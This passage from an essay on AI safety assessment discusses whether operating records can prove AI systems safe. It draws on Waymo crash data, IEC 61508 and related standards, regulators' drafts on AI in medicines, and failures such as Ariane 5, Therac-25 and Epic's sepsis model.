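Records of failures may lack important details. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can overrule a driverless car. The monitor can brake for no reason or fail to brake for a hazard, and a log that counts both as "failures" doesn't show which happened. They show that an assessor using such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. It may also be hard to tell whether a failure occurred at all. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented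 a crash or been unnecessary, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it.

### The driverless car record

Driverless cars probably have the fullest public record of any AI system that can kill people. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The last two columns of the table follow from its published percentages.

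| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | about 3 | about 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 80 | about 437 |

These numbers are large enough to show that Waymo's cars have a lower injury-crash rate than human drivers on the streets where they have driven. With three crashes in the first row, the multiplier is 7.75, so the record supports a serious-injury rate at least 87% below the human one. The any-injury comparison depends partly on an estimate that police never hear about 32% of human injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

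Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion with less data. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a July 2026 summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo had 4% more.

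The study *Rise of the machines* required judgement about what counts as a crash. Companies must report even trivial contacts to the federal government, so the researchers read the descriptions and decided which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), they also had to discard about a quarter of the reports, some because they were duplicates. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. For the others, the public knows about the failures but not the mileage (T), so nobody outside the companies can calculate a meaningful failure rate.

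Crash rates also miss some dangerous behaviour. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports a recall in June 2026 after several Waymo cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. When a car does this without hitting anything, those miles still count as crash-free.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because 271 million miles is too short a distance for a statistically significant result. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal, not counting any cases for which it could not obtain a police report. With no fatal crashes, Waymo would be almost exactly at the 275-million-mile threshold, but three would make its rate about the same as the national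 average for human drivers.

That average is also a doubtful comparison because it includes motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo's figures are for city streets. If the human death rate is lower on those streets, Waymo would need more miles. It is also unclear which deaths to count. In August 2026, after the period these figures cover, a car in Dallas hit a man, who was then thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count that ignores fault would include him. One such death raises the requirement from 275 to 435 million miles, even if no driver could have avoided it.

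Waymo's simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, are further evidence that deaths have fallen too. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Conservative Bayesian inference can include this kind of evidence in the prior, although a sceptic may want someone other than Waymo to run the simulations.

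Kalra and Paddock expected test fleets to need tens or even hundreds of years to collect enough miles. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's total was just over 220 million miles in March 2026. It had therefore grown by about 50 million in three months, and at that rate would have passed 275 million in July. This doesn't refute their argument, which was about proving safety before release, because Waymo collected most of its miles while carrying passengers.

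The 271 million miles also combine driving by many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because smaller groups would give less certain results, and it notes that researchers do the same for features such as automatic emergency braking. It uses separate tests and acceptance criteria to decide whether each new version is safe enough. The pooled record is therefore good evidence that this process has produced safe software on average, but it could take a while to show that a new version is unsafe.

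Waymo could now reduce this problem for injuries by publishing results for shorter periods. A version that stays in service across the fleet for three months covers about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have about ten crashes with a serious injury or a death over that distance, so three months without one would be strong evidence for that version on its own. But human drivers would cause only about half a death over the same distance, so even three months without a death would show very little about whether the new version is less likely to kill someone.

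## What do safety rules accept as proven, and where does that leave AI?

Very few products will ever have a record as long as Waymo's. Engineers have certified railway signals and chemical plants for decades without such a record, using standards that mostly cover how a product's makers developed it. These standards accept past use in place of some of that evidence, but on conditions that few AI models meet. Committees and regulators have begun to write rules specifically for AI, and they disagree about which kinds of AI to allow.

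### The four safety integrity levels

Many industrial safety standards are based on IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the second edition in 2010. The standard applies to equipment that carries out a *safety function*, such as opening a relief valve before the pressure in a tank gets too high.

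Engineers work out how reliable a safety function must be from the hazard it guards against. Suppose a tank would burst once in 20 years without protection, and the company and its regulator will tolerate at most one burst in 10,000 years. The safety function may then fail at most once in 500 demands. The standard sorts such targets into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), with a second scale for functions that operate continuously.

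| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The tank needs SIL 2. The Sizewell B requirement of 10⁻⁴ per demand lies on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

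For valves and sensors, engineers can calculate from known failure rates whether a design meets its target. They can't do this for software, because its failures come from design mistakes, and testing takes far too long at the higher SILs. So the standard lists development techniques and grades each one for every SIL. Lundteigen explains the grades in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university text. A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique has to explain why, but may replace a "recommended" one with an equivalent without explaining why. Anyone who uses a technique marked "not recommended" should justify it. A dash means the standard makes no recommendation.

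A SIL for software is therefore mainly evidence of careful development. A SIL 3 rating does not mean that anyone has observed the software failing less than once in 1,000 demands.

Long use plays a modest part in these rules. One of the hardware tables in Lundteigen includes "choice of well-tried components", which the standard recommends at every level. But it is one of six measures, and the designer has to pick only one of them, so someone who chooses thorough inspections instead can meet this requirement with brand-new parts.

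### What the 2010 edition has against AI

IEC 61508 does not ban AI, although many engineers believe it does and Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit it. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chip company Analog Devices, the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. By Lundteigen's own account of the standard's recommendation grades, a developer may still use a technique that is not recommended if they justify it, though an assessor may be hard to persuade.

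The entry also covers less than its reputation suggests. The table in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives its full name as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". It belongs to a list of techniques for designing a program's architecture and dates from the first edition, in the 1990s. The accompanying text describes a system that forecasts and corrects faults while the plant is running, using rules that its makers might derive directly from the specification. That sounds like an expert system of the 1980s. The text is rather favourable, and suggests that AI could support supervision "in a very efficient way" in a separate channel of the system.

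Read literally, the entry does not cover a neural network that detects people in front of a saw, because the network isn't correcting faults. The next entry, on dynamic reconfiguration, has the same grades and is closer to modern AI, since a robot that adjusts its own weights while working is reconfiguring itself.

Deleting both entries would not help the saw's makers much. Lundteigen lists properties that the standard calls for in safety software and that a trained network can hardly have. Two are simplicity and freedom from built-in design faults, which reviewers normally check by reading the code. Another is a correct specification, but a network's specification is only implicit in its training data. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a system that must detect every pedestrian. Somebody must first define "pedestrian" and decide whether the term includes a person in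 a wheelchair.

Most of the standard is therefore an obstacle to AI, and the famous line about AI is only a small part of it. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, similarly concludes that AI methods differ so much from the recommended ones that developers will need other kinds of safety argument. *Proven in use* is the obvious candidate, since it replaces evidence about development with evidence from operation.

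### What "proven in use" formally requires

Under IEC 61508, a developer who wants to reuse existing software can show that its makers followed the standard, assess afterwards a development that did not follow it, or argue that the software is proven in use. The last route is open only to an element with a clearly restricted and specified function. The developer also needs documents to show that:

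- the record belongs to one specific configuration, and not to a product line or a brand
- the earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones, or close enough
- an effective system existed for reporting failures
- the element has run for long enough

For the last point, an annex gives figures at 95% confidence for software in constant use, from 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 to 3 billion for SIL 4. These figures again come from the rule of three, applied to the strictest failure rate in each band.

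For hardware, the benefit of a good record is easier to see. Lundteigen works through a SIL 2 function that shuts a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Under the usual rules, the proposed pressure sensor is too complex to be trusted alone, so the plant needs two. If the sensor has a sufficient record, one is enough. But the engineers must then use higher failure rates in their calculations to allow for uncertainty in the data, and they may need the second sensor after all.

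The standard does not define sufficient hardware experience. The certification company exida suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten different applications, which would take 1,000 devices about 3.4 years. Lundteigen points out that manufacturers struggle to get complete failure data from customers, and that an upgrade can invalidate the data.

Car makers have a separate standard, ISO 26262, with four grades from A to D (the strictest). Its proven-in-use argument also requires a defined product, an analysis of any changes to it or its use, and field data. For grade D, the product must run for a total of 1.2 billion hours without an *observable incident*, meaning a failure reported to the manufacturer that could have endangered people. A million cars driven for 400 hours a year would reach that total in three years.

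The 1.2 billion hours give only 70% confidence. A product with exactly one incident per billion hours, the rate the standard is meant to exclude, would still have no incidents in that time about 30% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence would require 3 billion hours.

An AI model could meet the requirement for operating hours. If a manufacturer froze a pedestrian detector and installed it in a million cars, the detector would reach the required 1.2 billion hours in three years. Waymo's 271 million miles come to about 11 million hours at 25 miles an hour, which is less than 1% of the requirement, and they are spread across several versions of the software. Reporting failures is a bigger problem. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, the driver will probably never tell the manufacturer and may not even know about the miss. The manufacturer would also have to leave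 the detector unchanged for three years while competitors improved theirs.

The requirement for a restricted and specified function is the hardest for AI to meet. A model that classifies one kind of part under fixed lighting might satisfy it, but a general-purpose language model can't, because nobody can state in advance everything it does.

### Sorting AI into classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, is the first official attempt to fit AI into functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition has the same text. The report contains guidance but no requirements, and it sorts AI along two scales.

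The first scale classifies the technology. *Class I* covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards. For *Class II*, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary safety. For *Class III*, no such methods are known. One product can contain components from several classes. The libraries that do a network's arithmetic belong to Class I, while the trained model that runs on them more likely belongs to Class II or III.

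The second scale concerns what the AI is used for. Suppose the car park company wants a safety function that stops the bar from coming down on a cyclist.

| Usage level | Example at the car park |
|---|---|
| A1 | A neural network decides by itself whether to stop the bar |
| A2 | A conventional sensor decides, and a network checks the sensor for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Engineers use a network only while developing the safety function |
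| C | A network directs traffic outside the safety function, and so affects how often the bar has to stop |
| D | A network reads number plates, and strict separation keeps it from affecting the safety function |

Existing safety standards are enough at level D, whatever the class. At the other levels, Class II needs extra requirements, and the committee knew of no adequate methods for Class III. Only level D allows a model that keeps learning during operation.

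This is a sensible way to divide the problem, and most of the AI in a factory can be accepted without much argument because it can be kept away from the safety functions. The division is less helpful in hard cases, because whether a network belongs to Class II or III depends on whether adequate methods exist for showing that it is safe, which is what the assessor wanted to find out. The committee includes a technology's maturity among the factors to consider, but age alone doesn't move a network into Class I.

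### Ladkin's objection

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that TR 5469 is based on a view of AI that does not fit some of AI's oldest safety-related uses. In this view, an AI system consists of a *model*, which holds knowledge, and an *algorithm*, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. The algorithm resembles a software library, and engineers can often check it with existing methods.

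His counterexample is adaptive flight control. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost all its normal flight controls, and the crew steered with engine thrust until it crash-landed at Sioux City. NASA then built a system for a similar aircraft, the MD-11, in which pilots used the normal controls and a neural network translated their commands into engine thrust. The MD-11 landed with this system in 1995, and the network kept adapting during the flight.

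Here the learning part is the controller itself. Its output is a command to the engines, not information for a simpler program to use. A wrong command may crash the aircraft, so it makes no sense to treat the controller as a kind of library with no safety role of its own. Ladkin concludes that the guidance does not adequately address such systems.

I find no good reply to this last point in the report's own terms, but two of his other points are weaker.

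He calls the difference between a prediction and a command irreconcilable, although he acknowledges that the committee names prediction only as one example of an output. He also complains that TR 5469 defines neither "model" nor "algorithm". The published text does define "AI model", in broad words taken from another standard, but it does not define "algorithm". The table of classes does not cover a controller that keeps learning while it performs a safety function, which supports his conclusion, though he does not mention it.

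Ladkin prefers to ask whether a model is accurate on the inputs that matter and whether it can give a chain of reasons for each answer. A network that reads medical scans may use vague concepts, such as "abnormal", and still be accurate. These properties are closer to what an assessor needs to know than the system's layout, but Ladkin does not say how to turn them into a figure for risk.

### The third edition

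A new edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Voting on the general part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC, which still lists the 2010 edition as the published one. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The new edition replaces the general suspicion of AI with the classes from TR 5469. In 2025 the British standards body BSI (not the German security office) published a draft scope for comment in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. Under this draft, the standard applies to Class I software as it stands, and to Class II software together with extra requirements from a new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft makes no such provision for Class III. A note adds that hardware can have a SIL whatever class of software it runs. This matters to buyers because a supplier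 could truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer that runs a Class III network.

The software part keeps its binding annex on choosing techniques, at least in IEC's 2025 draft. It is unclear from the scope what grade, if any, AI will have in that annex. IEC has also revised the annex on "proven in use", with new wording, explanations and examples.

Much now depends on TS 22440, which is still in draft. Part 1 contains the requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes its scope as AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Part 3 contains worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft ended on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer developers of Class II systems to an unfinished document.

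Even the finished documents may not settle what counts as enough evidence for AI. In Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), the consultant Anton Alexeev writes that the standard's third edition makes some provision for non-deterministic algorithms but gives little detail, and that nobody has settled how much statistical testing they need. He seems to think an answer is a long way off.

### Trains and aircraft

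The railway industry is moving more cautiously. Its software standard, EN 50716, makes no recommendation on AI and machine learning for software at the lowest grade, below SIL 1, and recommends against them from SIL 1 upwards. A draft amendment of April 2026, which iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces in part, leaves these recommendations unchanged and adds only guidance. National committees had until 26 June 2026 to comment, and the catalogue gives April 2027 as the publication date.

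The drafters are cautious because of four problems that they are not confident anyone can solve, even with techniques now under development. First, developers have to show that the training data are complete and accurate enough. Second, they have to verify software whose structure they cannot analyse. Third, they have to check that the network has learned the right function, although people use machine learning when they cannot write that function down. Fourth, small, deliberate changes to the input can mislead a network that has learned correlations rather than causes.

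The amendment is less strict about AI used as a tool. It clarifies that the entry applies to the design of software that runs on the railway, and not directly to writing source code or to support tools. A programmer may therefore use a language model to draft code or test cases, as long as the usual checks follow. Because the supplier of an online tool may change its model at any time, the drafters advise developers to record the versions they used and to consider keeping local copies.

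In aviation, the software standard DO-178C allows applicants to use service history as evidence. They have to show that changes to the software were controlled, that its earlier environment was relevant and that users reported problems. These conditions are much like those for proven in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal for machine learning in November 2025 and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. A joint group from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been writing a matching development standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

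The FAA, the American aviation regulator, distinguished in its 2024 roadmap between *learned* AI, which its makers train and then freeze, and *learning* AI, which continues to change in service. Test results and service records for learned AI still describe the product in use, while those for learning AI may describe an earlier version.

### Medicines: standard software and frozen models

Drug manufacturers have long treated standard software as less risky than custom software. Their usual guide is GAMP 5, from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, whose second edition appeared in 2022. It divides software into these categories:

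- Category 1: infrastructure, such as operating systems and databases
- Category 3: standard products that a company uses as they come
- Category 4: products that a company configures for its own process
- Category 5: custom software

(Category 2, for firmware, no longer exists.) Programs further down the list generally need more validation. For a standard product, a manufacturer can rely partly on the supplier's testing and other customers' experience, and mainly checks that the product suits its purpose. Custom software has no other customers, so the manufacturer also has to examine the design and test the individual modules.

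AI does not fit neatly into these categories. A factory may buy a widely used inspection system and have it trained on photographs of its own vials. The program is then a configured product with many users, but no other factory has used the trained model. The manufacturer would be wise to treat the model as custom, however the vendor classifies it.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 to its rules on good manufacturing practice, with comments due by October. It is the first part of those rules to deal specifically with AI. The draft covers trained models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts a model in these applications only if the model is deterministic and does not learn during use. It states that generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical applications.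 A factory may use them for non-critical tasks if a qualified person is responsible for checking that each output is suitable.

The draft has more on which models it excludes than on why, but the reasons are easy to guess. Validation in a drug factory means testing a system, documenting the result and then controlling every change. If a model changes itself, the factory loses that control. And if a patient complains about a cracked vial, an investigator will want to run the vial's photograph through the model again and get the same answer.

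The case for frozen models is much stronger than the case for deterministic ones. Suppose a model inspects 3,000 cracked vials and catches them all. By the rule of three, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.1% of such vials. This inference fails if the model changes afterwards, but it still holds if the model can give different answers for the same vial, as long as the overall miss rate stays the same. Determinism therefore doesn't improve the estimate, though it does help people investigating a failure.

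Critics can also object that factories already control processes that vary. Batches of tablets differ slightly, so manufacturers take samples and set limits. Human inspectors get tired, and may pass a vial in the afternoon that they would have rejected in the morning. The draft itself requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, which may well be human inspection. Suppose inspectors miss 5% of defects, a deterministic model misses 3% and a generative model misses 1%. The draft would let the factory use the inspectors or the deterministic model, but not the generative model, which misses the fewest defects.

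A regulator could reply that decades of study have shown roughly what mistakes tired inspectors make, whereas a language model can invent a measurement that nobody took. This is a good reason to demand more evidence from generative models but a weaker one to exclude them by type, particularly as engineers can now make a language model give exactly the same output for the same input under controlled conditions. Such a model would pass the draft's test for determinism and still be excluded.

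The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s draft guidance of January 2025, by contrast, does not rule out any type of model. A company first states the question the model will help to answer and the *context of use*, meaning the model's exact role. It then judges the risk from how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. The company plans tests in proportion to that risk, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that use. If it isn't, the company can reduce the model's influence, add evidence or change the model.

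One of the FDA's examples is a model that checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could give a patient the wrong dose, so the consequences of an error are serious. But staff also measure a sample of vials before they release the batch, so the decision does not rest on the model alone. If they stopped measuring samples, the model would need stronger evidence.

The FDA's approach fits the evidence better because the agency assesses how a model performs in a particular job. It is also harder to apply. The FDA sets no pass mark, so a company may learn only after expensive tests that the agency wanted more evidence, while anyone can see within minutes whether Annex 22 excludes a type of model. The two texts also differ in scope. The FDA's guidance covers models that support regulatory decisions about a drug, and Annex 22 covers the systems that run in the factory.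 Where they overlap, manufacturers will often have to follow the stricter one, because a production line that supplies both Europe and the United States must satisfy both regulators, and few manufacturers would build a second line just to use a language model.

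## When does a good record fail to carry over to a new setting?

Under IEC 61508, a developer can call software proven in use only if the earlier conditions of use were close enough to the new ones. Engineers must judge what is close enough, and they have sometimes judged badly about components with excellent records. Two well-documented accidents from before the current wave of AI happened when a component stayed much the same but its surroundings changed.

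### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

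One part of that software aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Arianes, this let ground staff restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The engineers kept it anyway, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

The alignment program calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, ten seconds before the program was due to stop, the value became too large, the conversion failed, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second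 earlier. The main computer then read a diagnostic message as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct an error that did not exist.

Engineers had looked for this kind of fault and found seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left three unprotected because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right about the velocity value on Ariane 4, where the flight path kept it from reaching the limit. The fault could therefore not cause a failure on that rocket, but it was practically certain to cause one on Ariane 5.

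More successful Ariane 4 flights would have provided no evidence about high velocities. The 3/λ rule assumes that future uses resemble past ones, which was false in this case. The backup was designed on the assumption that two units rarely fail together. This is reasonable for parts that wear out, but two copies of a program that receive nearly the same inputs will usually fail together.

The good record also made it easier to skip a ground test with Ariane 5's trajectory, which alone would have exposed the fault. The project partners agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. In 1992 they also decided to use a simulated unit in the full-system tests, partly because they considered the real one fully qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted their technical arguments but saw a "definite risk" in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation.

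### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Eleven were installed in the United States and Canada, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and official documents.

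The Therac-25's predecessors, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, were versions of older machines with a computer added for convenience. They kept the hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that block the beam when something is wrong. For the Therac-25, AECL adapted software from the Therac-6 and borrowed routines from the Therac-20, but it did not duplicate all the interlocks and relied more on the software to keep patients safe.

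At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected the entry. If an operator made the correction fast enough, one part of the program used the old entry while another used the new one, and the software apparently had no check for the mismatch. The screen showed "beam ready". The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months after the accident. A second patient at the clinic died three weeks after the same thing happened to him.

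The Therac-20 had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that his machine's fuses blew up to three times a week when new students started using it, and then not for months. Leveson and Turner report that after the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing triggered the bug. The interlocks kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance.

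The Therac-20's harmless record was therefore a record of the software and the interlocks together. In dependability engineering terms, the software produced errors and the interlocks stopped them from becoming failures. A record that counts only failures leaves out such errors, so it is weak evidence of how the software will behave without the interlocks. The assumption that somebody notices every failure was also false, because for years nobody recognised the blown fuses as a software problem.

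AECL explicitly relied on past use. Its 1983 safety analysis left out software faults on the grounds that extensive testing, some of it "under field conditions", had reduced them. The analysis also gave, without justification, a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy. If that figure is per treatment, demonstrating it would take about 300 billion treatments without a failure.

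The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years without an accident. The machine had not changed by the day of the first accident, but the operator had become quicker with practice, and the fault depended on her speed. Operating conditions can change even when nobody moves the equipment or decides to use it differently.

Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used, not of the software itself. They also suggest that in many cases, rewriting software from scratch to get a clean, simple design may be safer than reusing it. The second point is weaker, because a rewritten program would have had new faults and the missing interlocks would have mattered just as much.

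In many AI systems, a person acts as the interlock. Suppose an insurer's staff correct a language model's draft letters before sending them, and few customers complain. That record covers only the corrected letters, so the insurer can't use it to judge the drafts unless it also counts the corrections. If it relies on the record to let the model send letters unchecked, it removes the corrections that helped keep complaints low. Shaw warns of this kind of "mission creep", in which successful products take on new responsibilities, and argues that people should demand more confidence in a product as its failures become more serious and fewer people are watching.

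### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal, so hospitals want to recognise it early. In 2018 the American software company Epic Systems released a model that gives every patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at their own hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used the discrimination score, also called the area under the curve (AUC). Here it is the share of pairs, each with one patient who had sepsis and one who did not, in which the patient with sepsis scored higher.

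Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the tool missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, and only about 12% of those alerts were correct.

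The model did worse in Michigan than at Epic's test sites partly because the two sides measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded scores from after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Because the Michigan test was stricter, nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap came from the change of hospital.

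In tests at other hospitals, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The formula was the same everywhere, so the differences must come from the patients, the hospitals' routines and the researchers' methods. A hospital that had read only the most favorable study could have expected much better results than it would get.

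Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, a clear improvement on the first version's 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. However, each site had adjusted the new model to its own patients before using it, so the study does not show how well an unadjusted copy would perform at a new site.

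The alert threshold did not carry over between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, a hospital in Michigan needed to set alerts at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If the Michigan hospital had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis.

More than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025. Their many years of combined use are poor evidence that it works, because use produces a record only if somebody checks the outcomes. The software cannot distinguish a patient whose sepsis it missed from a patient without sepsis.

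### One model, several scores

Even within one hospital system, a single performance figure can mislead. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, and compared its predictions in 198,494 encounters with three common definitions of sepsis. The same predictions gave an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

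The definition that gave an AUC of 0.89 overall gave only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The mix of patients probably explains the difference. In 68% of encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. Most pairs in the overall calculation therefore make the easy comparison between a patient with sepsis and someone well enough to leave. A doctor on a ward sees only admitted patients, so 0.75 is closer to what that doctor would experience.

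### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has far too few specialists to examine everyone at risk. Google developed a model that looks for this damage in photographs of the eye. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses who used the model at eleven Thai clinics.

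The model had done well in earlier tests, but the clinics differed from the laboratory in ways those tests did not cover. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly. The system had a strict standard for image quality and rejected about a fifth of the photographs. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections kept other patients waiting.

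Refusing to judge a blurred photograph is much better than guessing, but a test that includes only good photographs cannot measure how often a model will refuse. If a model rejects 21% of photographs and is right about 95% of the rest, only about 75% of patients leave with a correct answer.

The diagnoses themselves seem to have carried over well. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Specialists reviewed every image as a precaution, and the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease.

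The evidence from India is stronger. Google's model had screened more than 600,000 patients there, and *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a check on a random sample of 4,537 of them. The model detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so the researchers counted no clinically important misses. A neural network can evidently stay accurate across a very large number of new patients.

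This good result came from one product. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, an Indian study of several competing systems, found that they detected between 59.7% and 97.7% of cases and correctly cleared between 14% and 96% of healthy patients. A health ministry that bought one of the worse systems because AI eye screening had worked in India would be relying on another company's record.

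### Equal scores, different models

Even models that one company trains the same way can behave differently in a new setting. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem *underspecification*. Training searches for weights that give good answers on the training examples, and a large network usually has many sets of weights that do so equally well. Chance partly determines which set the search finds, because the search starts from random numbers.

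The researchers trained several copies of a model that differed only in those random numbers. The copies had almost the same accuracy on the usual test, which uses examples from the same source as the training data. Their results differed much more on *stress tests*, which deliberately change the conditions. The stress test for the eye-disease model used photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

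Something similar could easily happen at the car park. One copy of the barrier's model might recognise an 8 by its two loops, and another partly by its position, because domestic plates have digits only in certain places. Both would read domestic plates equally well, so no amount of testing on those plates would reveal the difference. But if a foreign plate has a B where domestic plates have a digit, the second copy may read it as an 8.

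A buyer therefore cannot tell from a good score in the old setting which of these copies they have. Ordinary software can also contain hidden assumptions, as Ariane 5's did, but an engineer may find them by reading the code. In a neural network, engineers mostly have to find them by testing, which requires some idea of what to test for.

### Which earlier cases count?

A failure rate always describes a class of cases, and every new case belongs to many classes at once. Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing between them the *reference class problem*. Suppose a Polish van arrives at the ferry terminal on a rainy night, and the barrier has never failed in two million openings. By the rule of three, the company could claim any of the following:

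| Earlier cases that the company counts | Openings, all correct | Highest failure probability at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All cars | 2,000,000 | 0.00015% |
| Foreign cars | 40,000 | 0.0075% |
| Foreign cars at night in the rain | 600 | 0.5% |
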